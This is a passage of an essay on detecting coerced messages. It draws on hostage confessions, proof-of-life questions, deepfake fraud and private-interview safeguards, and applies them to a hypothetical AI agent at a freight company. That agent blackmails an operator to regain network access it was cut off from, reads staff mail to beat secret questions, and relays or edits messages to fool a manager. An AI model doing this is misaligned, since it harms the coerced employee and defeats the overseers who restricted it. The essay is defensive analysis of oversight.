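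That spring the captors made the crew write to relatives and politicians. More than 200 letters had reached the United States by mid-April, according to a retelling of Jack Cheevers's book *Act of War* on Station HYPO, a website about the history of naval codebreaking. In the letters, the crew warned that they would face trial and possible execution unless the American government apologised. One marine began his letter with cheerful questions about his new baby and ended it by saying that time was running out. His wife could probably have recognised him in the questions, but his affection was no evidence that he had chosen to write the warning. The repetition of the same demand across 200 letters was much better evidence of a single author than anything in one letter.

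The crew also found ways to contradict what their captors made them say. Sailors raised their middle fingers in photographs and told guards who asked that it was a Hawaiian good-luck sign, according to Atlas Obscura's *North Korean Officials Had No Idea What Their Hostages Were Signaling*. Monash University's *The USS Pueblo Incident* reports that one prisoner wrote "this is a lie" in Morse code at the bottom of a confession.

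Their written jokes relied on words and references the captors didn't know. In his final confession Bucher declared his "fervent desire to paean" the North Korean navy and government. A paean is a song of praise, but he pronounced the word "pee on". He also swore by the Great Speckled Bird, the title of an American hymn, and claimed to have taken orders from Barney Google, a comic-strip character. Another statement borrowed a phrase from the definition of rape in American military law, and one of the captors' officers was very pleased with it, according to timpanogos.blog's *50 years ago, "Penetration however slight"*. An American sailor who had grown up with the same songs and comics could recognize the jokes without a sample of Bucher's prose for comparison.

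Even a well-known gesture could confuse people at home. A crewman named Law mailed one of the photographs to his uncle in Tacoma, who gave it to a local paper, and the Associated Press distributed it nationally. Station HYPO's *Hell Week* (2025) says that *The Detroit News* consulted deaf press operators who knew sign language and reported that the sailors were signing "help". *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* printed the picture without explaining the gesture, but *Time* then told its readers what it meant.

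The captors saw the magazine, confronted the officers with it, and searched every photograph and film of the crew for other hidden signs. In December 1968 they began beating the men to find out who had organised the deception. Station HYPO reports that on 7 December they beat the chief engineman, Monroe Goldman, until he could barely walk, and he admitted what the gesture meant. It also reports that they beat and questioned another man, Harry Iredale, for 39 hours without food, water or sleep. The crew called this period Hell Week. It ended on 19 December, four days before North Korea released them.

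*Time* told the captors what they had missed, as London had told the Germans in Jordaan's case. For the same reason, the freight company's manager should avoid mentioning odd wording in a reply that the agent can read.

American officials quickly recognized the most important facts about the *Pueblo* statements. By August the State Department was doubting the authenticity of another spying confession, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Doubt About 'Confession'*. But the officials hardly needed the wording to suspect duress. If 99% of such confessions come from people under duress, a reader can call them all forced, without reading them, and be right 99% of the time. By contrast, nearly all the messages the manager gets probably come from people acting freely, so he can't assume that cues which seemed so clear in prisoners' statements would work as well for him.

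### What observers achieve in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can set the share of false statements in advance and check every judgement. For *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (2005), Kassin, Meissner and Norwick paid prison inmates in Massachusetts $20 each to confess on camera. Each man confessed truthfully to the crime that had put him in prison and falsely to another inmate's crime. He made up the false confession from a one- or two-sentence description of the crime. The researchers varied which confession came first. They then chose ten confessions, five of them true, and played them to 61 students and 57 police investigators. Some watched the video, and others only listened.

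| Group | Correct judgements | True confessions believed | False confessions believed | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, audio | 64.1% | 70.0% | 41.9% | 6.25 |
| Students, video | 53.4% | 55.9% | 50.3% | 6.18 |
| Investigators, audio | 54.5% | 69.7% | 60.7% | 7.06 |
| Investigators, video | 42.1% | 57.9% | 73.6% | 7.65 |

Overall, observers were right 53.9% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Investigators were less accurate than students but more confident, and investigators who watched the video believed more of the false confessions than of the true ones. More experienced investigators did worse. One explanation is that police see few false confessions and so expect most to be true. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 21 students and 20 investigators and told everyone that half the confessions were false. The investigators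 believed fewer confessions this time, but they were right only 48.5% of the time and were still more confident than the students.

The conditions were easier than a real case in some ways and harder in others. The inmates had little at stake and only a few minutes to invent a story, and they may have been unusually good liars. But real interrogators often rehearse a suspect for hours and let slip details that only the culprit should know, so a coerced confession can be more convincing than anything in the experiment. Ten statements are also a small sample. Honts, Kassin and Craig repeated the experiment in 2014 with confessions from juvenile offenders, and their observers again did little better than guessing.

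Observers do about as badly with lies in general. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. These observers were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They judged lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, much as the students and investigators did.

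Such a judgement should hardly change the manager's mind. These observers called 47% of lies deceptive, but also 39% of truths, so a lie was only 1.2 times as likely as a truth to be called deceptive. If the manager thought there was a 10% chance that the operator was lying, and an average observer then called her a liar, he should raise his estimate to about 12%.

An observer's confidence isn't a useful guide to accuracy either. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 samples and found almost no correlation (.04) between how sure observers were and how often they were right. If two managers disagree about whether the operator sounds like herself, the more certain one is hardly more likely to be right.

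Researchers have suggested that observers do poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give few cues. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations and attributed the poor results mainly to the shortage of cues. People have strong intuitions about liars, and in the 153 samples the paper analysed on this question, they tended to think someone was lying if the person seemed incompetent. But liars and honest people behave so similarly that better advice about what to watch for would achieve little.

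There are two reasons not to apply these results too directly. First, nearly all the experiments contain equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the effects of this balance. Someone who trusts people by default will be right about half the time in such an experiment, but usually right in an office where most people are honest. Second, Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the observer already knew the speaker, whereas analysts of prisoners' statements rely on an earlier sample of the prisoner's speech. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against judging strangers by their manner, but much weaker evidence against relying on the judgment of a manager who has read the operator's messages for three years.

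Detecting lies is also a different task from detecting duress. The blackmailed operator is telling the truth when she says the backups are failing, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag her statement.

### Checklists and voice stress

Some investigators replace intuition with a checklist. Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which German psychologists developed for children's testimony about sexual abuse, has 19 criteria, such as unexpected complications and spontaneous corrections. People who remember an event are more likely to include these details than people who invent one. The psychologist Aldert Vrij reviewed the first 37 studies in 2005 and put the error rate in experiments at about 30%. That is lower than the error rate of unaided judgement, but far too high for an overseer who reads thousands of honest messages.

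Investigators using another checklist, Scientific Content Analysis, look for features such as changes of pronoun and missing denials. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2012) tested it in *Does the Truth Come Out in the Writing?* by having some people write truthfully about their last half hour and others invent an account. The checklist separated the two groups no better than chance. A simpler method, based on details of sight, sound, place and time, classified 71% of the accounts correctly. Bogaard and colleagues (2016) also found that Scientific Content Analysis could not distinguish true accounts of unpleasant events from invented ones.

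Both checklists are meant to detect invented experiences. The engineer with the false backup figures would do well on them because he did see the figures and could describe when and where. The operator would also do well if she described the failing backups.

Voice-stress software seems closer to what the manager needs, since a threat may frighten someone who is telling the truth. Its makers say it can detect tiny changes in the voice caused by stress. Damphousse and colleagues (2007) tested two such programs on more than 300 people in an Oklahoma jail, asking about recent drug use and checking the answers against urine samples. The programs caught about 15% of the people who lied and wrongly flagged about 8.5% of those who told the truth. Supporters object that people will not show much stress in a study where lying has no consequences.

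The software may still have made people more honest. About 14% of those in the study lied about drugs, compared with about 40% in earlier research without the software. A company could see a similar effect if it told staff that it analysed their calls, but this would be a poor way to help the operator because it would frighten her further.

Even software that measured stress accurately would have trouble detecting whether someone had threatened the operator. At ten past three in the morning, she is tired, the backups are failing and lorries are waiting, so she would probably sound stressed anyway. The CIA got more from the *Pueblo* tape by asking whose voice it was and whether someone had edited it, because the answers don't depend on the speaker's state of mind.

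Researchers on false confessions increasingly look at the conditions that produced the statement. Davis and Leo (2012), in *To Walk in Their Shoes*, argue that people judge confessions badly partly because they know too little about those conditions. A review of police-induced confessions by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) covers the tactics that lead innocent people to confess and which people are most vulnerable. For the manager, this would mean asking what the agent told the operator before she wrote, instead of analyzing her wording.

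### When an AI system writes the draft

The Pentagon could use Bucher's English as evidence because in 1968 a naval officer's statement normally contained his own words. Many employees now let an AI system draft or polish their messages. If the operator asked the agent to make her request sound professional, it could be full of phrases she would never choose herself.

Machine-sounding wording becomes less useful to an overseer as a sign of coercion as more people write that way in ordinary messages. Suppose every message that an agent forces someone to send sounds machine-written. If only 1% of ordinary messages sound like that, the style is 100 times as likely in a forced message as in an ordinary one. If half of them do, it is only twice as likely. If 10 in every 10,000 messages are forced, the chance that a machine-sounding message is forced is about 9% in the first case and 0.2% in the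 second.

Untrained readers often can't tell AI-written text from human writing. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people whether short self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, were written by a person or an AI system. The participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. They took contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but an AI system can easily produce both.

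Practised readers can do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five people who frequently used AI models for writing. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI-generated ones. But those were whole articles, each either human-written or AI-generated. The operator's message is a few lines long and may mix her words with the agent's, and models have changed since 2025.

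Even perfect detection would show only who wrote a message, not whether the sender was coerced. The Claude users who later wrote that a message "wasn't me" had sent a chatbot's words without being threatened, while a blackmailed operator could type every word herself. An agent with access to her sent mail could also imitate her, including her usual spelling mistakes, so familiar wording doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

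AI drafting also makes it harder for her to hide a warning. Bucher's captors didn't know the comics and songs he referred to, but a language model could probably identify them, and it may recognise a pun or an old joke faster than the manager would. If she plants an error, the agent may correct it as routine editing, without detecting the warning. A code that she and the manager had agreed on in person would be safer.

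The message's content is more useful to the manager than its tone. In it, the operator says that the unusual traffic was a routine software update, which she could not have seen on her own screen. He can ask her how she knows. If she says the agent told her, he learns that the claim's only source is the agent the security team cut off, though he still doesn't know whether she is afraid of the agent.

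## Proof of life and what it proves

If the manager writes back to ask how the operator knows about the software update, the reply will come from the operator's account, but an agent that maintains the company's mail could have written it. Kidnap negotiators have a similar problem when a stranger phones and claims to be holding someone. They ask for proof of life, which is evidence that a captive is alive at a given time. It is usually the answer to a personal question. The method takes little effort and works well for its purpose, but an overseer could easily mistake a good answer for a sign that the person is speaking freely.

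### How negotiators use personal questions

*Family First* (Davidson, 2013) advises aid agencies to collect proof-of-life questions before anyone travels and keep them in a sealed envelope. Only the field worker and a few close relatives or friends should be able to answer them. A good question recalls a happy time, such as childhood holidays, and has an answer that a frightened person can easily remember. It avoids religion, politics and anything else that might anger a captor, as well as facts that appear on social media, such as a first school. If kidnappers might seize two colleagues together, the questions must concern a time before the two met. Otherwise the kidnappers could press one of them to guess the other's answer.

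A "communicator", who carries messages but has no power to decide anything, handles the kidnappers' first call. Romano's *International Kidnap Negotiations* (2007) recommends having a request for proof of life ready for that call. The best proof is a live conversation with the hostage, according to *Kidnap response*, an article by a kidnap consultant published by the Humanitarian Practice Network. If the kidnappers refuse, the communicator gives them a question to take to the hostage. The words should be easy to pronounce, because the caller may speak little of the language.

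The answer may take a while if the hostage is somewhere else. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, because someone may have garbled the question or the hostage may have forgotten. The communicator then tries a simpler question. If the answers keep coming back wrong, the hostage is probably dead or the caller is a fraud.

Negotiators ask for proof of life repeatedly as a case goes on. EISF's *Abduction and Kidnap Risk Management* (2017), a guide from a network of aid organisations, recommends asking at every contact, with exceptions such as several calls in quick succession. Proof matters most after a long silence, a death threat or an expired deadline, and just before payment. Each question works only once, because kidnappers who have relayed an answer could repeat it after the hostage has died. Agencies therefore need a supply of questions, and Hostage International's *Coping During a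 Kidnapping* (2019) tells relatives to expect to be asked for a series of them.

Almost a year after kidnappers seized the South African photographer Shiraaz Mohamed in Syria, an anonymous caller used a middleman to take him ten questions. The answers went back to a charity, Gift of the Givers, and his family confirmed that only he could have given them, the Mail & Guardian reported. The caller also passed on a message that Mohamed was "very happy with the questions". The family could check the answers against their own memories, but they could not check the message that way.

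### Why a new question is better than a recording

A photograph shows that someone was alive when it was taken. Kidnappers can kill the hostage afterwards and send the picture days later. A newspaper in the frame shows the earliest date the picture could have been taken, and EISF suggests that recordings include a reference to a recent event for the same reason. But in both cases, the hostage could still have died before someone has to decide whether to pay.

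A new question closes most of that gap. If the family thinks of it at noon and the right answer arrives at two, the kidnappers probably had access to someone who knew the answer during those two hours. They could not have recorded a reply in advance, because they didn't know the question. But they might have learned the answer earlier by chatting with the hostage, so EISF warns against questions whose answers could come up in casual conversation.

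A correct answer proves less the more easily an impostor could have found or guessed it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a caller has the hostage. Real kidnappers give the right answer 90% of the time, and impostors guess it 2% of the time. After a correct answer, the chance that the caller is genuine rises to about 92%. If impostors could find the answer online half the time, that chance would rise only to about 31%.

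Asking more questions helps only if an impostor would have to find each answer separately. If all ten of Mohamed's answers had been in one diary, someone with the diary could have given all ten as easily as one.

### Identity, life, recency and freedom

Identity and freedom are separate questions about a hostage's answer, just as they are about the operator's message. Proof of life adds two more: whether the person was alive when they gave the answer, and whether they gave it recently enough to matter. The usual kinds of evidence, assuming they are genuine, compare as follows:

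| Evidence | Identity | Alive when made | Recency | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated photograph | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph with a newspaper | Yes | Yes | Back to the paper's date | No |
| Correct relayed answer to a new question | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | No |
| Live conversation with new questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Negotiators ask for proof of life to learn whether the hostage is still alive and whether they are dealing with the actual captors. They already know the hostage isn't free, so the last column doesn't show a failure of the method.

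Coercion doesn't make a wrong answer to a proof-of-life question more likely. The kidnappers want the hostage to answer correctly, because otherwise nobody will pay them, and the hostage wants the same. If captives and free people both answer correctly 95% of the time, a correct answer doesn't change the probability that someone is a captive. A hostage could answer wrongly as a protest, but would risk convincing the negotiators that the caller was a fraud. Open Briefing's *How to use the MOTSS*, a security standard for travellers, calls for proof-of-life questions and also a distress code word, which, unlike the questions, is meant to signal duress.

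Anything a hostage says beyond the answer to a proof-of-life question is no better evidence that they are speaking freely. EISF warns anyone who may speak to a hostage that the kidnappers may have supplied a script. The European Federation of Journalists' *Safety Handbook for Journalists* advises captives to say on the phone or on video only what their captors ask for or allow. This is sensible advice for staying alive, and a captive who follows it will sound cooperative.

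*Abduction, kidnapping and hostage situations* (Humanitarian Outcomes, 2025) describes "tiger kidnapping", in which criminals seize someone close to an employee to force the employee to commit a crime, such as opening a secure building so that the criminals can steal cash. The employee is not held captive, so a guard at the door would see the right person, alive. The employee could also answer any number of questions about childhood holidays while still acting under duress.

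### What hostage videos show

Viewers of a video can also look for guards, ropes or signs of fear. In 2018 Rossin, Craun and colleagues, mostly from the FBI, published an analysis of how often various features appeared in 18 proof-of-life videos from international terrorist groups. Each was the first video released after a kidnapping, and together they showed 36 hostages.

Most videos contained only one hostage. Viewers rarely saw the hostage-takers, and visible restraints and physical contact between captor and captive were uncommon. Most of the hostages spoke, but what they talked about varied widely.

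This is good evidence that a coerced person can appear alone and untied. Nobody else was visible in most videos made by terrorists, so an overseer has little reason to relax when a person appears alone on a video call.

Every person in the study was a hostage, so it can't show how to tell a coerced speaker from a free one, or how many free people a given sign would wrongly flag. Most videos showed one hostage but the average was two, so a few must have shown several. The behaviour of hostages in the same video probably depended on the same captors and script, which makes the sample effectively smaller than it looks. These groups also made their videos for governments and families, so the signs might be quite different with other kidnappers, and especially with an AI system that has private leverage over an employee.

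A larger analysis has the same limitation. In Security Magazine, Matthew Fields examined 51 videos of 62 hostages from 2003 to 2017. Captors appeared in 37% of the videos. Fields classified 59% as having a "directed narrative", presumably because the hostage seemed to be following instructions, but the hostages in the other 41% were captives too. He mainly wanted to know which hostages would survive, and some signs did seem to predict that. For example, the captors killed every hostage they had filmed kneeling. But those signs concern what captors intend, so they don't help determine whether an ordinary-looking speaker has a captor.

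### When voices and faces can be faked

Until recently, a clear recording at least established who was speaking. EISF accepted videos and dated audio messages as proof of life in its 2017 guide. Humanitarian Outcomes still calls recordings helpful in its 2025 guide, but "not definitive proof of life", because AI can copy voices and videos. The guide recommends asking for an intimate detail that the kidnappers are unlikely to know.

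In a virtual kidnapping, the caller demands a ransom for someone who hasn't been kidnapped. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns that the criminals alter pictures from social media and send them to relatives as proof of life. Close inspection often reveals mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo or a badly proportioned body. Some senders use messages that disappear after a set time so that relatives can't study the picture for long.

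The FBI doesn't mention AI in this warning, and ordinary photo editing could produce such pictures. Better tools will presumably make fewer mistakes, so relatives shouldn't assume a flawless picture is genuine. The FBI also advises families to take a screenshot, agree on a code word, and try to reach the supposed victim before considering payment. These steps should stay useful longer than looking for mistakes in the picture.

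Families in real kidnappings have become suspicious too. In one recent case, a kidnapped woman's children told whoever was holding her that "voices and images are easily manipulated" and that they needed to know she was alive, according to GoTranscript's *Family Seeks Two-Way Contact, Proof of Life in Kidnapping*. Ideally, according to the report, they would speak to her directly and ask things only she would know. Convincing fakes can also do harm when nobody uses one, because relatives who doubt a genuine recording can delay a rescue or a payment.

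Companies have lost money to the same trick. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The original message had made the employee suspicious, but the call reassured the employee, who sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million). Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, and reported that the figures on the screen gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee.

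One unexpected question might have exposed footage like that. Later the same year, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone impersonating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, in an apparently convincing voice. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller didn't know and hung up.

### Secret words, live challenges and meeting in person

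A secret word is the simplest defence, and it works even if the imitation is perfect. But anyone who hears the word can use it afterwards, so a family that says it on a call with a possible impostor should choose a new one, just as negotiators don't reuse a proof-of-life question.

Live challenges need no preparation. The person receiving the call asks the caller to do something unpredictable, such as turning sideways, passing a hand in front of the face or whispering a sentence. Software that imitates someone in real time may handle ordinary talking well but make visible or audible errors on a movement or sound its makers didn't plan for.

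Mittal and colleagues tested the idea for phone calls in *PITCH* (2025). They recorded 100 people performing 20 kinds of vocal challenge and had voice-cloning systems imitate them. On a deliberately difficult set of clips, half of them fake, human listeners were right 72.6% of the time and detection software 87.7%. Suppose each is as accurate on real voices as on fake ones, and the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a caller is fake. The manager's estimate should then rise to about 23% if a listener judges the voice fake, or about 44% if the software does.

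Those results are good enough to justify a second check, but not an accusation. They will also go out of date, because whoever builds the next voice-cloning system can train it on the challenges that defeated the last one. A secret word doesn't have this problem, since better imitation won't reveal a word the imitator has never come across.

Meeting in person makes faked media irrelevant. At ten past three in the morning, the manager could ask a supervisor at the depot to walk over to the operator's desk and quickly find out whether she is there and whether she sent the message. A visit would also get around a common tactic in virtual kidnappings, in which criminals keep the target on the phone to stop them from contacting the supposed victim. If a message gives reasons not to call or visit the sender, the manager should be more determined to do so.

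### When the agent has read the mail

Most proof-of-life questions rely on the kidnappers being strangers. The freight company's agent may have years of the operator's messages, her calendar, her personnel file and transcripts of her meetings. It could find the name of her first pet in an old chat where she mentioned it. The Ferrari executive's question would fail against such an agent if Vigna had recommended the book by email.

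The manager can't easily judge which facts are safe. He may remember a conversation in the car park that nobody wrote down, but he doesn't know whether she described it to a friend that evening from her work account, where the agent could find it. They would be safer inventing a word unrelated to her life and, as with a duress code, keeping it off any system the agent can read, including meeting transcription software.

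The American military is similarly careful with such secrets. The Naval Postgraduate School's *CCMR ISOPREP Instructions* (2017) explain how staff and contractors should prepare facts that would identify them to rescuers after a kidnapping. They email most of the ISOPREP form, but must leave out the identifying statements and a four-digit number and read those to the security office over a landline that isn't a hotel's. The facts must not be in public records or on social media, so someone could use where they met their spouse but not where they married, which is on record.

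Each statement must contain enough detail for at least four questions, and preferably six. One example statement describes a first car by its colour, year, model, seller and price. Four such statements give rescuers at least 16 questions, so they can ask a new one each time.

The freight company could copy the format, but it would need to keep the answers somewhere else. The security office writes the statements into a form, which is reasonable if outsiders are the threat. At the freight company, the agent looks after the servers, so it could read a file of staff secrets stored there. EISF notes that some aid organisations have moved their questions from sealed envelopes to electronic storage, which would be less secure in this case. Paper in a locked drawer is better, as long as nobody scans it.

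Using a secret can also expose it. If the manager asks for the word by chat and the operator types it, the agent can read both messages and give the right reply next time. The manager should ask on a phone the company doesn't run and the agent can't listen to, and the two should agree on a new word when they next meet.

Even a secret that the agent has never seen may not help if the agent controls the channel. Kidnappers who don't know the name of a hostage's holiday home can ask the hostage, and the agent could do the same with the operator. Suppose the manager replies to the request for network access by asking for the secret word. The agent removes the request from the thread, forwards only his question to the operator as a routine security check, and sends her answer back to him. Her answer is genuine, but he now thinks it confirms a request she never saw. A correct answer shows that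 whoever is on the other end can reach her, but not that she wrote anything else in the conversation.

The manager can prevent this by calling her on that separate phone, asking for the word, and then asking what she wants and why. If the agent invented the request, she will be puzzled, and he will know the request isn't hers. If the agent is blackmailing her, she will probably give the right word and repeat the request convincingly, because a failed check would make him ask what was wrong. To find out about the threat, he would have to give her a safe chance to talk about it.

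## Hearing the person alone and suspending the effect of their words

The manager could give the operator that chance by talking to her alone, where neither the agent nor anyone who reports to it can listen. He could also treat her request as having no effect until she is free and repeats it. Neither method requires him to notice anything odd about her message, which is an advantage because observers are bad at spotting lies and false confessions.

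An admission made in private is also much better evidence than odd wording. Suppose 10 of 10,000 relayed requests come from people under duress, half of those people would admit it in a private interview, and one person of the 10,000 would invent a threat. The interviews would produce five true reports and one false one. A denial is weaker evidence. If the manager thought there was a 10% chance that someone was threatening the operator, her denial should lower his estimate only to about 5%, because half of the people under threat would also deny it.

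### What a bank must do before it accepts a wife's guarantee

English banks ran into this problem when husbands borrowed money for their businesses and wives offered the family home as security. A wife who had signed under her husband's undue influence could later ask a court to set the guarantee aside. Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues (2001), in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)*, set out what a bank must do to protect both her and itself:

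1. The bank writes directly to the wife. It tells her that a solicitor must confirm having explained the documents to her, and that she will then be unable to dispute that they bind her. It asks her to choose the solicitor and waits for her own reply.
2. The bank sends the solicitor the financial facts, such as the husband's existing debts and the purpose and terms of the new loan. If the husband won't agree to this, the loan cannot go ahead.
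3. If the bank suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it tells the solicitor why.
4. The solicitor meets the wife face to face, without the husband. The solicitor explains in plain language that she could lose her home, tells her that the decision is hers alone, and asks whether she wants to proceed.
5. With her permission, the solicitor confirms in writing to the bank that this has happened.

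A bank must do all this whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if nothing seems wrong. The bank therefore accuses nobody by holding the meeting, and a frightened wife doesn't have to ask for it herself. The Court of Appeal had already applied the same principle to a junior employee who gave an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft, secured on her own flat. The freight company could likewise require a private conversation before anyone widens the agent's access, whoever makes the request.

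According to Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, the steps, including the meeting, are meant to make it less likely that a husband will wrong his wife, not to discover whether he has. He refused to make solicitors certify that nobody had put improper pressure on the wife, because many wives would be outraged by the necessary questions and solicitors would seldom have the information to judge the answers.

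Lord Bingham expected the procedure to remove nearly all the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. The solicitor has the bank's figures and can correct a false story immediately. A coerced wife knows that she has something to tell, but the solicitor can't do much about a threat she faces at home. By the same reasoning, a private meeting might help the backup engineer more than the operator, provided whoever meets him brings figures from the storage provider.

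The scheme is weakest on independence, because the wife's solicitor may also act for her husband. Lord Nicholls accepted that this might inhibit her, but thought the benefit of a separate solicitor would usually not justify the cost. Lawyers for the wives had argued that the advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. Lord Nicholls responded by specifying what the advice must cover.

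Whether that was enough depends partly on how often husbands apply such pressure. Lord Nicholls presumed that the wronged wives were a small minority. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, an alternative judgment written from a feminist perspective, Auchmuty says that such pressure is common and notes that an earlier judge counted eleven decisions on the matter in eight years. Counting court cases can't settle the question, because a wife who gave in to pressure has no reason to sue if the business survives and the bank never claims the house.

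### Interviews with living organ donors

The UK is stricter about organ donation. A transplant from a living donor is a crime unless the Human Tissue Authority, the regulator, is satisfied that the donor has consented freely and that nobody has offered a reward. An independent assessor must first interview the donor and the recipient separately.

The Human Tissue Authority's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015, updated 2024) shows how many precautions it takes to interview a donor in private. The assessor has no connection with the family or the transplant team, and does not share the findings with that team. Relatives may not act as interpreters. On a video call, the assessor can ask the donor to turn the camera around the room, and the recipient may not stay on the line even with the sound and picture off. If the donor wants to withdraw, the assessor helps them tell the transplant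 team.

In most cases the assessor also sees the donor and recipient together, to watch how they behave and to ask again about pressure and rewards. The freight company should probably not copy this step, because a joint conversation with the operator and the agent would show the agent what the manager suspected.

There is little evidence of how often these interviews uncover pressure. The Human Tissue Authority refused no living donations from 2017 to 2021, according to its reply to a member of the public (*Freedom of Information request*, 2022). It approved 1,115 in 2024/25, so it probably considered several thousand over those five years. Hospitals may have already turned away the doubtful cases, the prospect of an interview may have deterred people from coercing donors, or the assessors may have missed some coercion. The count of refusals also leaves out donors who withdraw during the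 interview, because the regulator need not make a formal decision in those cases, which would be the most informative.

Some kidney donors report pressure when researchers ask. In *Decision making around living and deceased donor kidney transplantation*, a qualitative study, 10% of donors said they had felt social pressure from relatives and 25% from doctors. One recalled a doctor saying that the patient would die without a kidney. In *Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation*, which uses a German registry, 92% of 1,231 donors said donating had been their own idea, and about 3% said medical staff had suggested it. The two results are compatible, because a donor can have the idea first and come under pressure later.

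The regulator also defines duress as losing the ability to decide, which is different from feeling pressure, so this doesn't show that the regulator should have refused one donor in ten. But the share who felt pressure from doctors is a good reason to keep the assessor outside the transplant team, because the organisation that arranges the interview may be a source of pressure.

### A coached donor

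A well-prepared person can pass a private interview. *R v Obeta and others sentencing remarks* (Johnson, 2023) describes how Obinna Obeta received a kidney at a London hospital in 2021 from a man he falsely called his cousin. Obeta had coached the donor to lie and obtained a fabricated affidavit about their relationship. The hospital's doctors and the independent assessors believed the two men.

In 2022 Obeta helped Ike Ekweremadu, a wealthy Nigerian senator, try the same thing. They brought a young street trader from Lagos to London as a donor for Ekweremadu's daughter. The evidence suggested that an interpreter on the hospital's staff had corruptly agreed to coach the trader and provide a suitable translation. If so, even the interpreter was working for the people who controlled him.

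The doctors again believed the story about the cousins, but they refused the transplant after interviewing the young man. He clearly didn't understand the process, and his reaction to hearing that he was there to discuss a kidney donation was another warning sign. A coach can fairly easily supply the answer to "Are you doing this freely?", but it is harder to prepare someone for open questions about what will happen to him and why he wants it. The manager could ask the operator to explain the change she is requesting and what would happen if he refused.

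The hospital did not tell the police or its own safeguarding team, and the young man remained with the people who had brought him. A kidney specialist later examined him where he was staying, and he came to believe that the people holding him would take him back to Nigeria for the operation. He ran away, slept rough for two nights and walked into a police station, where staff listened carefully and recognised that he might be a victim of trafficking. According to the Human Tissue Authority's *UK conviction for human trafficking organ removal offence* (2023), this second case never reached the regulator. The hospital's refusal prevented the transplant but left him in danger. Similarly, if the manager refuses the operator's request and sends her back to her shift, the agent can punish her for failing.

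### The prisoners who refused to go home

The Korean War was a much harder test, with thousands of interviews planned and armed states disputing the answers. When the fighting stopped in July 1953, both sides held prisoners who said they did not want to go home. The United Nations side had 22,604 of them, 14,704 Chinese and 7,900 Korean. The communist side had 359, including 23 Americans and one Briton. China and North Korea insisted that their men were refusing out of fear, and the dispute had delayed the armistice for more than a year.

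The two sides agreed to hand these prisoners to a Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission. Its members were Sweden, Switzerland, Poland, Czechoslovakia and India, which chaired it and supplied the guards. For 90 days, each side could send "explainers" to tell its own men that they were free to return. A prisoner heard them in a tent, with members of the commission and an observer from the side that had captured him present. The tent had two exits, one towards home and one back to the prisoner's compound, so a man who chose to go home did not have to face his fellow prisoners again.

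Very few changed their minds:

| Outcome | Held by the UN side | Held by the communist side |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to go home at first | 22,604 | 359 |
| Went home after all | 628 | 10 |
| Left for India | 86 | 2 |
| Still refused at the end | 21,839 | 347 |
| Died, escaped or went missing | 51 | 0 |

About 2.8% of each group went home. Western governments treated the result as proof that the refusals were sincere. The main objection is that the pressure came from other prisoners, and the commission never separated the men from them for long. Anti-communist leaders had controlled many of the Chinese and North Korean compounds since before the armistice. They had beaten and sometimes killed men who wanted to go home, and the violence continued under the Indian guards.

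These leaders could also keep their men away from the tents. Sessions took place on only about ten days, and about one in seven of the prisoners handed over by the UN side attended. Disputes over the arrangements took up much of the remaining time, and the communist explainers sometimes kept one man for so long that few others could be heard. The Indian chairman, General K. S. Thimayya, was unwilling to force prisoners out because many might have died. The commission's Indian, Polish and Czechoslovak members reported that a man who wanted to go home had to act secretly and in fear for his life, but the Swedish and Swiss members did not join that report.

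The official view has some support, because only a few per cent of the men who reached a tent chose to go home, although the exit was right in front of them. If terror in the compounds had been the only reason for refusing, many more would presumably have taken it. But those men had come with their leaders' permission, after months of being told what to say. Some also had anti-communist slogans tattooed on them, in certain cases by force, so they had reason to fear returning to China. I think we can conclude only that many refusals were genuine and that at least 628 men would have gone home if they had been free to choose.

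The threat can also come from the people offering freedom. Two of the 23 Americans, Edward Dickenson and Claude Batchelor, changed their minds and came back. The US Army court-martialled both for their conduct as prisoners and sentenced Dickenson to ten years and Batchelor to life, which it later reduced. The operator similarly fears being punished for the check she skipped, so the company should promise beforehand that an employee who reports blackmail will not lose their job over what the blackmailer knows.

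### A resignation from Riyadh

An overseer who can't arrange a proper interview can still refuse to act on the statement. On 4 November 2017 Saad Hariri, the prime minister of Lebanon, resigned in a televised speech from Riyadh, the Saudi capital. He blamed Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and said he feared assassination. Many Lebanese suspected Saudi Arabia had forced him to resign. President Michel Aoun said he would not accept the resignation until Hariri came home and explained it in person.

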